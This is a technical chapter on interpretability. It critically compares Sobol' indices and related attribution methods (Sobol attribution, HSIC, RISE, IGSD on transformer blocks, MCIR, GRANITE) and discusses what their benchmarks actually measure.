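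## Sobol' indices on image regions and on parts of a transformer

The heatmaps of clothing could not show whether LeNet used the space between the legs of trousers, because nobody had altered that space and run the network again. Several methods automate this kind of test by repeatedly hiding random parts of one image and scoring each part by its effect on the network's output.

### Random masks instead of random data

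In the loan population, the random quantities were income and postcode, which are correlated. Here the analyst keeps the image x fixed and draws a random mask M = (M₁, …, M_d), with one number for each region of the image. The function under study becomes

g(M) = f(x with each region i hidden to the extent given by Mᵢ)

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, but the analyst draws the mask values independently, so the independence assumption holds by design. The results for independent inputs therefore apply to g, and a region can have a positive total Sobol' index only if changing that region alone changes the output for some partly hidden versions of the image.

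A positive score is therefore evidence of reliance, which a score based on association can't provide. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) similarly describes such methods as closer to faithful explanation than gradients because they measure how the model behaves when evidence is kept or removed. But the score covers only one image and the changes that the mask can make to it.

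### Sobol attribution

Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, applied total indices to masks in this way:

1. Divide the image into a grid of 11 by 11 regions.
2. Draw two tables of 32 masks. Each mask has 121 values between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves a region unchanged, 0 replaces it with a baseline colour such as black, and values in between fade it.
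3. Form the hybrid tables for the Jansen estimator, run the network on all the masked images and compute each region's total index.
4. Enlarge the grid of indices to the size of the image to make a heatmap.

This takes 32 × (121 + 2) = 3,936 runs per image. Each index is estimated from only 32 pairs of masked images, but using 20 pairs gave an equally good result on the main benchmark.

That benchmark, called *deletion*, removes pixels from the highest-scoring to the lowest and averages the network's score for the class along the way. A lower average is better. *Insertion* starts from a blank image and adds the highest-scoring pixels first, so a higher average is better. The main competitor was RISE, a 2018 method that hides random regions, typically 8,000 times, and averages the masks weighted by the class score.

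On 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, Sobol attribution scored better than RISE on deletion, where lower is better, for all four networks tested (0.104 to 0.121 against 0.114 to 0.127). Integrated Gradients, which needs access to the network's gradients, did better than both on three of the four. On insertion, RISE scored much better than Sobol attribution, for example 0.546 to 0.370 on ResNet50V2. Fel and colleagues consider insertion less relevant because it tests images close to the blank baseline. But their masks fade each region by half on average, so the images they use are also far from the original.

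They argue that interactions between regions matter, partly because RISE beats *occlusion*, which hides one region at a time. That comparison is doubtful, because occlusion scored worse on deletion than a random order of pixels on all four networks. This suggests a fault in how they ran it. Their comparison of first-order and total indices is better evidence. These scored 0.170 and 0.121 respectively on ResNet50V2, with similar gaps on the other networks.

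Fel and colleagues also checked how often the highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box drawn around the object. Sobol attribution beat RISE on this test too. However, Fel and colleagues note that the test assumes networks rely on the same regions as people do.

### HSIC attribution

*Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) replaces the total index with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a kernel-based measure of statistical dependence. A kernel is a function that gives the similarity of two values. Here, the similarity of two outputs is 1 if they are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

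They hide each region completely with probability ½. With such masks, the formula for a region's HSIC reduces to

⅛ × (s₁₁ + s₀₀ − 2s₁₀)

where s₁₁ is the average similarity of two outputs when the region is visible in both images, s₀₀ when it is hidden in both, and s₁₀ when it is visible in one and hidden in the other. The score is zero exactly when the output has the same distribution whether or not the region is visible.

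Like the other measures that compare whole distributions, HSIC can therefore miss a region that acts only in combination with others.

HSIC's main advantage is speed, because it uses the same masked images for every region. With a grid of 7 by 7 regions and 764 runs, it took 0.96 seconds per image, compared with 5.25 for Sobol attribution and 8.43 for RISE. Part of this advantage probably comes from the coarser grid. On a 7 by 7 grid, Sobol attribution with 32 pairs would take 1,632 runs instead of 3,936. The more accurate version of HSIC takes about as many, 1,536.

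The deletion scores in the two papers, where lower is better, were:

| | ResNet50 | VGG16 | EfficientNet | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobol attribution, 2021 and 2022 | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.107 |
| RISE, 2021 | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.114 |
| RISE, 2022 | 0.114 | 0.106 | 0.113 | 0.115 |
| HSIC with 1,536 runs, 2022 | 0.105 | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.093 |

The Sobol scores are identical in both papers although the later test used 1,000 images instead of 2,000, so Novello and colleagues may have copied them. RISE's scores changed by up to 0.015, which is as large as its biggest gap to Sobol attribution in 2021, and RISE scored better than Sobol attribution on two networks in the later test, so Sobol attribution's 2021 lead is not secure. HSIC had the best deletion scores of the methods that need only the network's outputs, while RISE remained the best on insertion. Novello and colleagues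 suggest that deletion favours sharp maps and insertion favours spread-out ones. If so, part of the ranking reflects how sharp or spread out each method's maps are.

Later comparisons mostly test other things. In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), which concerns very large images, a new method concentrated its scores on the annotated objects better than older masking methods did in all 36 comparisons. These comparisons again measure agreement with people's annotations. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reports that the peaks of HSIC maps consistently fall in high-scoring parts of RISE maps. Both methods hide random regions, so they could share the same errors even when they agree.

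HSIC can also score pairs of regions. Novello and colleagues compute the score for two regions together and subtract their separate scores. This difference measures only the interaction if the kernel for the masks meets a certain condition, and they give a kernel that meets it when regions are hidden half the time. In a photograph of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, while the highest-scoring single region, around the eye and forehead, scored 8.2. But they selected the images to illustrate interactions, and the largest of 1,176 noisy estimates, one for each pair in a 7 by 7 grid, will tend to be too high.

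They also applied HSIC to YOLOv4, an object detector. In one picture the detector labelled a zebra as a cat, and the HSIC map highlighted a real cat in the corner. Removing the cat and running the detector again would show whether the cat caused the mistake.

### What the mask, the baseline and the grid decide

A region's score can change a great deal with the share of the image that the analyst hides. Suppose a network's score for "cat" rises by 1 if at least one eye is visible, and by a further 0.5 if the tail is visible. The total indices are:

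| Chance of hiding each region | Each eye | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.17 | 0.83 |

Both rows are correct for the same network and image, but they describe different sets of altered images. When the masks hide little and one eye is hidden, the other is almost always visible and makes up for it, so most of the variance comes from the tail. When the masks hide half of the image, the other eye is often hidden too, so losing one eye often matters.

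Fel and colleagues ran into this problem when they explained classifiers of film reviews by removing words. For the language model BERT, masks that removed half the words gave a deletion score of 0.598, worse than the 0.531 for removing one word at a time. Masks that removed 5% of words improved the score to 0.527. The study used a signed version of the total index, which also records whether removing a word raises or lowers the prediction.

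The baseline can determine whether a region gets any score. If the baseline is black, masking a black region leaves it unchanged, so its total index is exactly zero however the network uses it. The dark space between trouser legs would score zero even if LeNet relied on it heavily, but a grey or white baseline could give it a high score.

The baseline affects the benchmarks too. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the choice of baseline strongly affects how explanation methods rank on deletion and insertion. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses two kinds of perturbation in its tests for a similar reason. A method that fades regions to grey also has an advantage on a test that removes pixels by turning them grey.

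The grid limits what the score can detect within a cell. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell of an 11 by 11 grid covers about 400 pixels, and the mask fades them all by the same amount. If a network responds only to the difference between two equally bright pixels in the same cell, fading the cell keeps them equal and the output does not change. The cell then scores zero, even though the network relies on both pixels.

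### From one image to a dataset

One can average the heatmaps of many images to try to find out what a network relies on in general. Whether this works depends on how one averages, because each map shows shares of the variance for its own image.

Suppose masking changes the output a lot for one image, with a variance of 1, all of it due to the left side. For another image, the variance is 0.0001, all of it due to the right side. Averaging the two maps gives each side 0.5, although the right side hardly affects anything. A better method is to average before dividing:

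(average over images of E[Var(f | M₋ᵢ)]) / (average over images of Var(f))

Both variances come from varying the mask while the image stays fixed, which gives the left side 0.9999 and the right side 0.0001. The pooled score can also be interpreted by treating the image as one more random input, drawn independently of the mask. If a position's pooled score is zero, masking that position has no effect for essentially any image in the population.

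But a position in a photograph doesn't always contain the same thing. If a network uses only the animal, and the animal is on the left in half of the photographs and on the right in the rest, each side may get a pooled score of 0.5. That score then depends as much on where photographers place animals as on what the network uses. Pooling makes more sense for forms, where a field always has the same meaning, or for aligned images such as passport photographs.

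With pooling, the analyst must also choose a baseline. The analyst could instead replace each region with the same region from another randomly chosen image. Doing this independently for every region gives an ordinary total index under independent sampling, which includes unrealistic combinations of regions.

### Concepts as inputs

Sobol' indices can also score *concepts*, patterns in a network's internal activations that may correspond to ideas such as "praise for the actors". A concept is supposed to mean the same thing in every text, so its score over a whole dataset is easier to interpret than a pixel's.

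*COCKATIEL* (2023) describes such a method for text classifiers. The method collects the activations that many pieces of text produce at one layer and approximates them as the product of two tables with no negative numbers. One table lists the concepts, and the other gives the amount of each concept in each text. The method then multiplies these amounts by random masks, rebuilds the activations, runs the rest of the network and computes each concept's total index.

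A positive index shows that the later part of the network responds when the amount of this concept changes. But the index depends on how the first step divides the activations into concepts. Suppose two concepts contribute equally to the output, so each has an index of 0.5. If the procedure splits one of them into two equal halves, each half has an index of 0.17 and the other concept's index rises to 0.67, even though the network is the same. The index also does not test the name people give to a concept, which is an interpretation.

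Jourdan's thesis on fairness in language processing, *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues* (2024), uses this kind of ranking to reduce bias. The method, TaCo, finds the concepts that contribute most to predicting a sensitive attribute and removes them from the network's internal representation of the text. A high score here shows that a predictor of the sensitive attribute uses the concept, but not that a classifier trained for another purpose, such as predicting someone's occupation, also uses it.

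### Swapping parts of a transformer

In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) apply a similar index to the components of transformers, the networks behind current language models. Each layer of a transformer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP block, which processes each position separately. Each block adds a vector to a running total, from which the model predicts the next word.

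Their method is called Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition, or IGSD, and tests one block at a time:

1. Run a prompt and record the margin Y, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer.
2. Choose a donor prompt at random from the ten that are most similar in their margin and in how much each layer contributes directly to the answer.
3. At the last position of the original prompt, replace the block's vector with the one from the donor and record the new margin, Y_swap.
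4. In a separate run, replace the vector with zeros and record Y_zero.
5. Over 500 pairs of prompts, compute

ST_swap = E[(Y − Y_swap)²] / (2 Var(Y))

and the same quantity for Y_zero. The difference between them, δ = ST_swap − ST_zero, is positive if wrong content disrupts the answer more than missing content does. Guo and colleagues then call the block a "content-transport channel". If δ is negative, they call it a "deletion-sensitive substrate", a part whose removal damages the computation.

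They tested GPT-2 small, which has 24 such blocks, and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 56. The three tasks were recalling facts, identifying which of two people in a sentence is the recipient of an action, and continuing a repeated pattern.

For facts in GPT-2 small, the MLP block in layer 0, the first layer, had the highest ST_swap at 0.181, followed by the attention block in layer 9 at 0.044. In one example, the model correctly completed "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". Replacing the layer 0 MLP block's vector with its vector from "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved the correct answer from 1st to 95th place. Three standard importance methods, including replacement with zeros, ranked this block only 9th to 13th.

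The way Guo and colleagues summarise the changes probably explains much of the discrepancy, which they attribute to the difference between replacing content and deleting it. Their zero-ablation ranking appears to use the average drop in the margin, in which rises and falls cancel, whereas ST_swap squares the changes before averaging them. In an appendix, they report that the early block also ranks first when they measure deletion with the squared index, whether they replace its vector with zeros or with its average.

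### What the swap score measures

The contrast δ also tends to be positive by construction. Suppose a block adds either +1 or −1 to the margin, equally often and independently of everything else. Deleting this contribution gives a mean squared change of 1. Replacing it with one from an independent donor gives 2, because the mean squared difference between two independent draws is twice their variance.

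For the early block in GPT-2 small, ST_swap was 2.31 times ST_zero, not much more than this. Guo and colleagues derive the general relation themselves: for a block whose effect is roughly additive, δ is positive when the variance of its contribution exceeds the square of its mean. They also check that δ stays positive when they replace the block's vector with its average instead of zeros, but this is nearly guaranteed in the additive case.

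The choice of donor provides a better test of whether content matters:

| Source of the replacement | Early MLP block | Layer 9 attention block |
|---|---|---|
| Matched factual prompt | 0.181 | 0.044 |
| Random factual prompt | 0.202 | 0.048 |
| Prompt from the task about recipients | 0.196 | 0.083 |
| Random noise | 0.101 | 0.033 |

Noise carries no content, but it produced more than half the effect of a matched donor in the early block and three-quarters of it in the later block. A large part of ST_swap may therefore reflect the effect of any disturbance.

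Guo and colleagues also chose donors that shared either the subject or the relation (such as "is a citizen of" or "performs") with the original prompt. For the early block, ST_swap was 0.214 when both differed, 0.172 when the subject was the same and 0.081 when the relation was the same. For the attention block in layer 9, using the same subject reduced ST_swap from 0.067 to 0.014, while using the same relation had little effect. They conclude that the early block carries information about the relation and the later one about the subject.

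The result for the later block fits earlier research on how these models retrieve facts. The highest-scoring attention head in layers 9 to 11 was one that earlier studies had identified as a retrieval head. The result for the early block may have a simpler explanation. Prompts with the same relation often end in the same word, and a block in the earliest layer, tested at the last position, probably responds mainly to that word. In the Yahoo example, the swap replaced a vector computed at "by" with one computed at "in". Testing donors with a different relation but the same last word would help show whether the block responds to the relation or to the word.

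The early block's score also varies widely between relations. It was 0.93 for "owned by", the relation in the Yahoo example, but no more than 0.10 for half of the 22 relations tested. The results depend on the task too. In the task about recipients, δ was −0.122 for the early MLP block and +0.446 for the attention block in layer 9. In Qwen, the attention block in layer 0 had the largest swap effect on facts, but its δ was strongly negative, so it is not a content channel by the paper's criterion. Qwen's early MLP block does have a positive δ.

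These swaps, unlike image masks, do not make the inputs independent. Later blocks compute their vectors from those of earlier blocks, so a donor vector may not fit the other activations, just as a shuffled column may not fit the other columns in correlated data. Guo and colleagues prove that ST_swap is close to a true total index if the swap resembles an independent redraw and the blocks' activations are nearly independent, but the second condition is unlikely to hold closely in a transformer.

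They discard any block with a score above 1, because a true total index cannot exceed 1. This happened for 3 of the 72 combinations of block and task in GPT-2 small, none of them involving facts. The check catches some bad cases, such as the savings example, where swapping in another applicant's bank balance gives a score of 2. But a score below 1 doesn't show that the altered activations are realistic.

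In a follow-up test, Guo and colleagues swapped the early block's vector but held the outputs of the late layers at their original values. This removed 82% of the effect, so most of the effect reaches the answer through those layers.

They also deleted the outputs of 22 of the 24 blocks at the last position, keeping only the two with the highest ST_swap. The model then chose the right answer 70.0% of the time, compared with 91.2% when intact, 57.4% with the top two blocks from the zero-ablation ranking and 59.5% with two random blocks. The swap ranking thus picks out a useful pair of blocks for recalling these facts, but it has no clear advantage over the zero-ablation ranking for larger sets. Accuracy was 75.4% with its top four blocks and 81.6% with its top eight, compared with 78.0% and 81.4% for the zero-ablation ranking.

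## Tests where the right answer is known or can be checked

Guo and colleagues checked their ranking of transformer blocks by deleting all but the top-ranked ones and rerunning the model. Other researchers compare rankings with data they generated themselves, or train a new model on the top-ranked inputs. A ranking can pass one of these tests and fail another.

In a *planted-structure test*, the researcher writes the rule that generates the data and so knows which inputs the label depends on. But a network trained on the data may have learned a different rule. The test can check a measure of reliance only if the researcher also knows the function the network computes, for example by reading the weights of a linear model.

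In a *deletion test*, the researcher hides either the top-ranked inputs or all the others by replacing their values, then reruns the same network. A large change in the output shows that the network relies on the hidden inputs as a group, at least for the chosen replacement values. It does not show that every input in the group matters.

In a *retraining test*, the researcher trains a new model on the selected inputs and measures its accuracy. This shows what the inputs can predict, whether or not the first network used them. In the loan population, a new model trained on postcode alone would have some success, even though the first network doesn't use postcode. The first network in the savings example does rely on the other person's money, but a new model trained on that input alone would fail.

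### A benchmark that counts suppressors as mistakes

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, planted suppressor variables in small synthetic images. Each image has 8 by 8 pixels, belongs to one of two classes and is the sum of three parts:

1. *A signal* in the upper left and lower left corners, whose sign depends on the class.
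2. *A distractor* in the upper left and upper right corners, whose strength is random and unrelated to the class.
3. *Noise* in every pixel, correlated between pixels.

The upper right corner shows how strong the distractor is, so a model can use it to remove the distractor from the upper left corner. By itself, the upper right corner carries no information about the class.

Wilming and colleagues argue that an input should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained two linear classifiers, one of them a single-layer neural network. Both classifiers were almost perfectly accurate at the highest signal strength. The researchers then tested whether explanation methods gave higher scores to pixels associated with the class than to other pixels.

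The main measure is the probability that a randomly chosen associated pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen unassociated one, so random scoring would give 0.5. Permutation importance and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one prediction, levelled off at about 0.6. Methods based on the covariance between each pixel and the model's output came close to 1. Permutation importance even scored the upper right corner higher than the lower left corner, which contains only signal.

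One of the successful methods, the feature importance ranking measure (FIRM), is closely related to Sobol' indices, which they did not include under that name. FIRM measures how much the average output varies with one input. With the formula they used, squaring the FIRM score and dividing by the output variance gives the first-order Sobol' index for normally distributed inputs, so both rank the pixels in the same order.

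A first-order index therefore does well on this benchmark for the same reason that it gives the suppressor in the savings example a score of zero. That suppressor's total index is 0.5, which the benchmark would count as a mistake. The linear models' weights also did badly on the benchmark, because they highlighted the upper right corner. Those weights completely describe how each pixel affects the output, so the benchmark cannot be a test of reliance.

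Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing which inputs influence a model can help with debugging, but they argue that suppressors and signal-carrying inputs are correlated, so changing one at a time shows little about how the model behaves in normal use. They also worry about how people interpret explanations. In their example, the normal level of a disease marker differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A model can diagnose more accurately by subtracting the normal level for each sex, and a doctor who sees that sex influences the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor.

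The concern is reasonable, but an auditor checking whether a model treats people differently by sex needs to know that the model uses sex, and the criterion classes sex as unimportant. Wilming and colleagues also suggest reporting only inputs that are both associated with the label and influential in the model, which would hide the use of sex too.

The criterion can also miss interactions between inputs. In the earlier example of two coins, neither coin alone is associated with the label, so no input could count as important. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may not suit non-linear problems, where the information can lie in combinations of inputs.

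### Scoring near-duplicates with MCIR

A network can spread its reliance over several near-copies of the same input. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, propose a score that gives an input credit only for information its close relatives lack. They call it the Mutual Correlation Impact Ratio and calculate it in four steps:

1. For input i, choose a small *neighbourhood* of other inputs that depend strongly on it. The standard setting considers at most six inputs whose correlation with i is at least 0.6 in either direction.
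2. Estimate U, the information that input i gives about the model's output once the neighbours are known. This is called conditional mutual information.
3. Estimate J, the information that input i and its neighbours give together.
4. Compute C = 2U / (U + J).

The score ranges from 0 to 1. In the loan population, postcode adds no information about the prediction once income is known, so it scores 0. Income adds 0.72 bits once postcode is known, and the two together give 1 bit, so income scores 2 × 0.72 / 1.72 ≈ 0.84. MCIR therefore gives an unused input no credit for its correlation with a used one, as long as the used one is in the neighbourhood.

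MCIR also detects the suppressor in the savings example, because the other person's money is informative once the bank balance is known. But the original example violates one of the method's assumptions, because the two inputs completely determine a continuous output. U and J are therefore infinite, and the ratio is undefined.

Sengupta and colleagues illustrate near-duplicates with an output of X₁ + 0.5X₃ plus noise with a variance of 0.25. All the inputs are standard normal, X₂ is an unused input correlated with X₁, and X₃ is independent of both. If X₁ and X₂ are each other's neighbours and X₃ has none, the scores are:

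| Correlation of X₁ and X₂ | X₁ | X₂ (unused) | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 0 | 1 |

The score of X₁ falls almost to zero although its weight in the formula stays the same. When two inputs are exact duplicates, both score zero, and Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that the original cannot be identified from the data. Total Sobol' indices behave the same way on correlated data.

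A different problem affects inputs without neighbours, such as X₃. Such an input scores 1 if it gives any information about the output, however little, so X₃ outranks X₁ as soon as X₁ has a correlated neighbour, even though X₃ has half the weight. A high MCIR score therefore means that an input's information is unique among its neighbours, but the input may still have little effect on the predictions. Sengupta and colleagues call an empty neighbourhood degenerate and leave it out of their comparisons of neighbourhood sizes, but their procedure still uses one when no other input passes the screening.

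MCIR can also miss interactions. In the earlier example of a product of two independent inputs, neither is in the other's neighbourhood, and both score zero.

### What the near-duplicate experiments show

For their main stress test, Sengupta and colleagues simulated 4,000 hours of household electricity use. The label depends on four inputs: base load, heating and cooling, the fridge, and solar power. They added up to 40 near-copies of the base load and measured how much each method's ranking of the four original inputs changed. On their scale, 0 means the same order as before and 2 means the reverse order. They compared MCIR with ordinary mutual information and with PCIR, an earlier score from the same group that does not take neighbours into account:

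| Near-copies added | MCIR | Mutual information | PCIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.47 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 1.27 | 1 |
| 40 | 0.53 | 1.33 | 1 |

Four inputs form six pairs. If there are no ties, a value of 0.47 means about 1.4 pairs swapped order on average, and 1.33 means four did. Mutual information was more stable than MCIR with five copies and much less stable with ten or more.

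The instability of mutual information is unexpected, because mutual information measures how the output relates to one input at a time. Adding columns to the table cannot change it unless the model's predictions also change. Either the predictions changed when the copies were added, or the estimates are noisy. Both possibilities would make the comparison less informative about the measures.

Stability is also a doubtful standard, because a method that returned the same ranking for every dataset would get a perfect score on this test. By MCIR's logic, the base load should lose credit once it has near-copies among its neighbours, so its rank may have to fall.

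A second experiment on the same simulation has a clearer answer key, because it compares the inputs in the formula with correlated proxies. It includes *leave-one-covariate-out*, which measures the loss in accuracy when a model has to do without an input. Averages over ten runs were:

| | Core inputs found in the top four | Credit given to proxies | Drop in fit when top inputs are deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
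| MCIR | 83% | 1% | 0.66 |
| Leave-one-covariate-out | 78% | 1% | 0.48 |
| Leave-one-covariate-out, weighted by region | 85% | 1% | 0.54 |
| Shapley effects | 38% | 66% | 0.68 |

Shapley effects gave two-thirds of the credit to proxies, as expected from the way they split the variance that correlated inputs share. This ranking is by far the worst when compared with the planted formula, but it is as good as MCIR's in the deletion test, because the difference of 0.02 is well within the standard deviation between runs of about 0.12. The model may well use some of the proxies, in which case part of the error measured by the planted-structure test is a correct description of the model.

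### MCIR on real data

The results on real data are mixed, as Sengupta and colleagues say. They trained a random forest to recognise six activities, such as walking and sitting, from 561 smartphone sensor measurements. They then checked how similar the list of top 30 inputs stayed when they computed the scores on part of the data. They measured similarity by dividing the number of inputs on both lists by the number on at least one.

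With 60% of the data, MCIR had the lowest overlap of the four methods (0.63), and HSIC, the kernel-based dependence measure, had the highest (0.79). When Sengupta and colleagues counted strongly correlated inputs as the same, MCIR was the most stable method with 20% and 40% of the data but not with 60%. They also varied how strongly inputs had to be correlated to count as the same. In that comparison, SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, had an overlap of at least 0.92, while MCIR had an overlap of 0.58 to 0.64.

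MCIR's rankings were also close to PCIR's, with a rank correlation of 0.83 on the phone data and 0.99 on the simulated household data before any copies were added. PCIR ignores neighbours, so taking them into account made little difference to the rankings there. This may be partly because of the automatic procedure that decides how many neighbours to use, which chose only one in all 48 combinations of settings and sample sizes in one test. One neighbour is enough to detect an input that copies another, but not one that is the sum of two others.

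The choice of estimator matters more. On the household data, Sengupta and colleagues compared their default estimator with one based on nearest neighbours. The overall rankings had a correlation of 0.73, but the two top-ten lists had an overlap of only 0.40, which means they shared between five and six inputs on average. Two lists of ten drawn at random from the 20 inputs would share five on average.

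The default estimator transforms each variable to a normal distribution and then uses correlations. It can therefore return zero for an input that completely determines the output, as in the earlier example of X squared. The guarantee that a score of zero means the input adds no further information applies only to the true value of the measure.

Most of the models in these experiments are random forests or boosted trees, so the results say little about neural networks.

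### Keeping the top pixels of a digit

Sadeghi and Matwin (2024), in *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a Comparative Case Study*, compared six methods on a small convolutional network that recognised handwritten digits with 99% accuracy. Besides Sobol' indices and delta, they tested four that are common in engineering:

- *Morris* changes one input at a time by a fixed step, starting from many random points. It reports the average size of the effect and how much the effect varies.
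- *DGSM* averages the squared derivative of the output with respect to each input.
- *FAST* varies each input in waves with its own frequency and looks for that frequency in the output.
- *RBD* is a cheaper variant of FAST that uses a single frequency for all inputs.

One test ranked the 784 pixels by each method and measured how accurately the digits could be classified from only the top 684, 584 and so on down to 84. The total Sobol' index and the two Morris scores gave the best results. With 84 pixels, Morris was the most accurate, but no method reached 80%. With 684 pixels, all the methods did about equally well.

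Sadeghi and Matwin do not say how they filled in the missing pixels or whether they trained a new classifier on the remaining ones. If they trained a new classifier, a ranking could do well without showing what the original network relies on.

The comparison also gave the methods very different amounts of data. The sample sizes were 50 for Morris, 100 for FAST, 300 for Sobol', 400 for RBD and 1,000 for delta and DGSM. If these are the base sizes that the SALib software takes as input, delta had only 1,000 runs, the fewest after RBD, while Morris had 39,250 (785 per starting point) and Sobol' had at least 235,800.

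That is too few runs for 784 pixels. If all the pixels contributed equally to a roughly normal output, each would have a true delta of about 0.01. With ten cells of 100 rows, chance alone would give an unused pixel an estimated delta of about 0.08 or more. Delta's weaker result may therefore be due more to the sample size than to the measure. The experiment does not show how the two would compare with equal numbers of runs.

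Sadeghi and Matwin also judged the heatmaps by whether the centre of the image scored higher than the edges, because the digits are centred. This is a reasonable way to check whether the heatmaps show where the information about the digit is, but a less reasonable way to check whether they show what the network relies on. Edge pixels are nearly always black in the training images, but the network may still respond to them when an analyst's sampling makes them bright. A high score at the edges would then be correct.

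### Where explanation methods agree

When the right answer is unknown, researchers sometimes look for agreement between methods. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) shows that many methods disagree because they treat interactions differently, as first-order and total Sobol' indices do, or because they differ in whether they keep the correlations between inputs.

GRANITE divides the data into regions in which two chosen methods agree as closely as possible. It uses a decision tree, which splits the data on one input at a time and keeps the split that most reduces the disagreement. Herbinger and colleagues illustrate it with the function

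f = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄

where X₂ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, X₁ is standard normal, and X₄ depends on X₃. If the inputs are sampled independently, X₁ has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 0.5. After a split on X₂, the product becomes 3X₁ in one region and −3X₁ in the other, and both indices equal 0.5 in each region. A split on X₃ similarly removes the disagreement between methods that keep the correlation between X₃ and X₄ and methods that break it.

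GRANITE was applied to two years of hourly bicycle rental data. In a boosted-tree model, the working-day variable affected predictions only through interactions with other variables, so its first-order index was about zero but its total index was not. Splitting the data by working day and time of day made the two indices' rankings more similar. Temperature mattered more than the year on non-working days but less on working days.

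They also trained a neural network on these data and measured how much of the original disagreement was left, averaged over five runs:

| Methods compared | 2 regions | Up to 4 regions | Up to 8 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect curves for single rows and their average | 26% | 10% | 3% |
| Permutation importance and the accuracy gained from an input alone | 36% | 12% | 3% |
| Average effect curves that keep or break correlations | 37% | 15% | 11% |
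| Permutation importance that keeps or breaks correlations | 21% | 9% | 2% |

They learned the regions on training data and measured disagreement on test data, so overfitting alone does not explain the reduction. The first row is closely related to Sobol' indices. Herbinger and colleagues prove that with independent inputs, the squared disagreement between these curves equals the sum of the gaps between total and first-order indices, when the indices are not divided by the output variance.

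But agreement does not show that either method is right. If an input has only one value within a region, every measure of variation scores it zero there. In the example, X₂ scores zero in both regions although the function relies on it, and the only sign of its role is the split itself.

A split does not prove reliance either, because GRANITE could split on an input that the network ignores. In the loan population, postcode has a first-order index of 0.36 if the calculation keeps its correlation with income and 0 if the calculation breaks that correlation. Splitting the applicants by district removes this disagreement, because postcode no longer varies within either group.

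### A planted shortcut needs a control

A more direct test of these measures would train a network to use a *shortcut*, a feature that happens to predict the label in the training data. None of the experiments above does this. A simple example shows what such a test would need.

Suppose images belong to two equally common classes that differ in the shape of an object. The researcher adds a small black or white mark to each image, and its colour matches the class 95% of the time. One network learns to use only the mark. A control network, trained on images with random marks, learns to use only the shape. Coding both features and the outputs as +1 or −1 and scoring both networks on the marked images gives:

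| Measure | Shortcut network: mark | Shortcut network: shape | Control network: mark | Control network: shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Total index, original data | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Total index, independent sampling | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All four measures rank the mark first in the shortcut network. But the first-order index and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov measure also give the mark a high score in the control network, which ignores it, so testing only the shortcut network would not reveal this problem. The total index on the original data distinguishes the two networks, but only because the mark sometimes disagrees with the class.

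With real networks, the researcher would first have to confirm what each one learned, for example by changing only the mark and recording how often the prediction changes. To compute the last row for images, the researcher can treat the area around the mark as one input and the rest of the image as another, then swap marks between images. Swapping breaks the correlation between the mark and the class without turning the object into noise.
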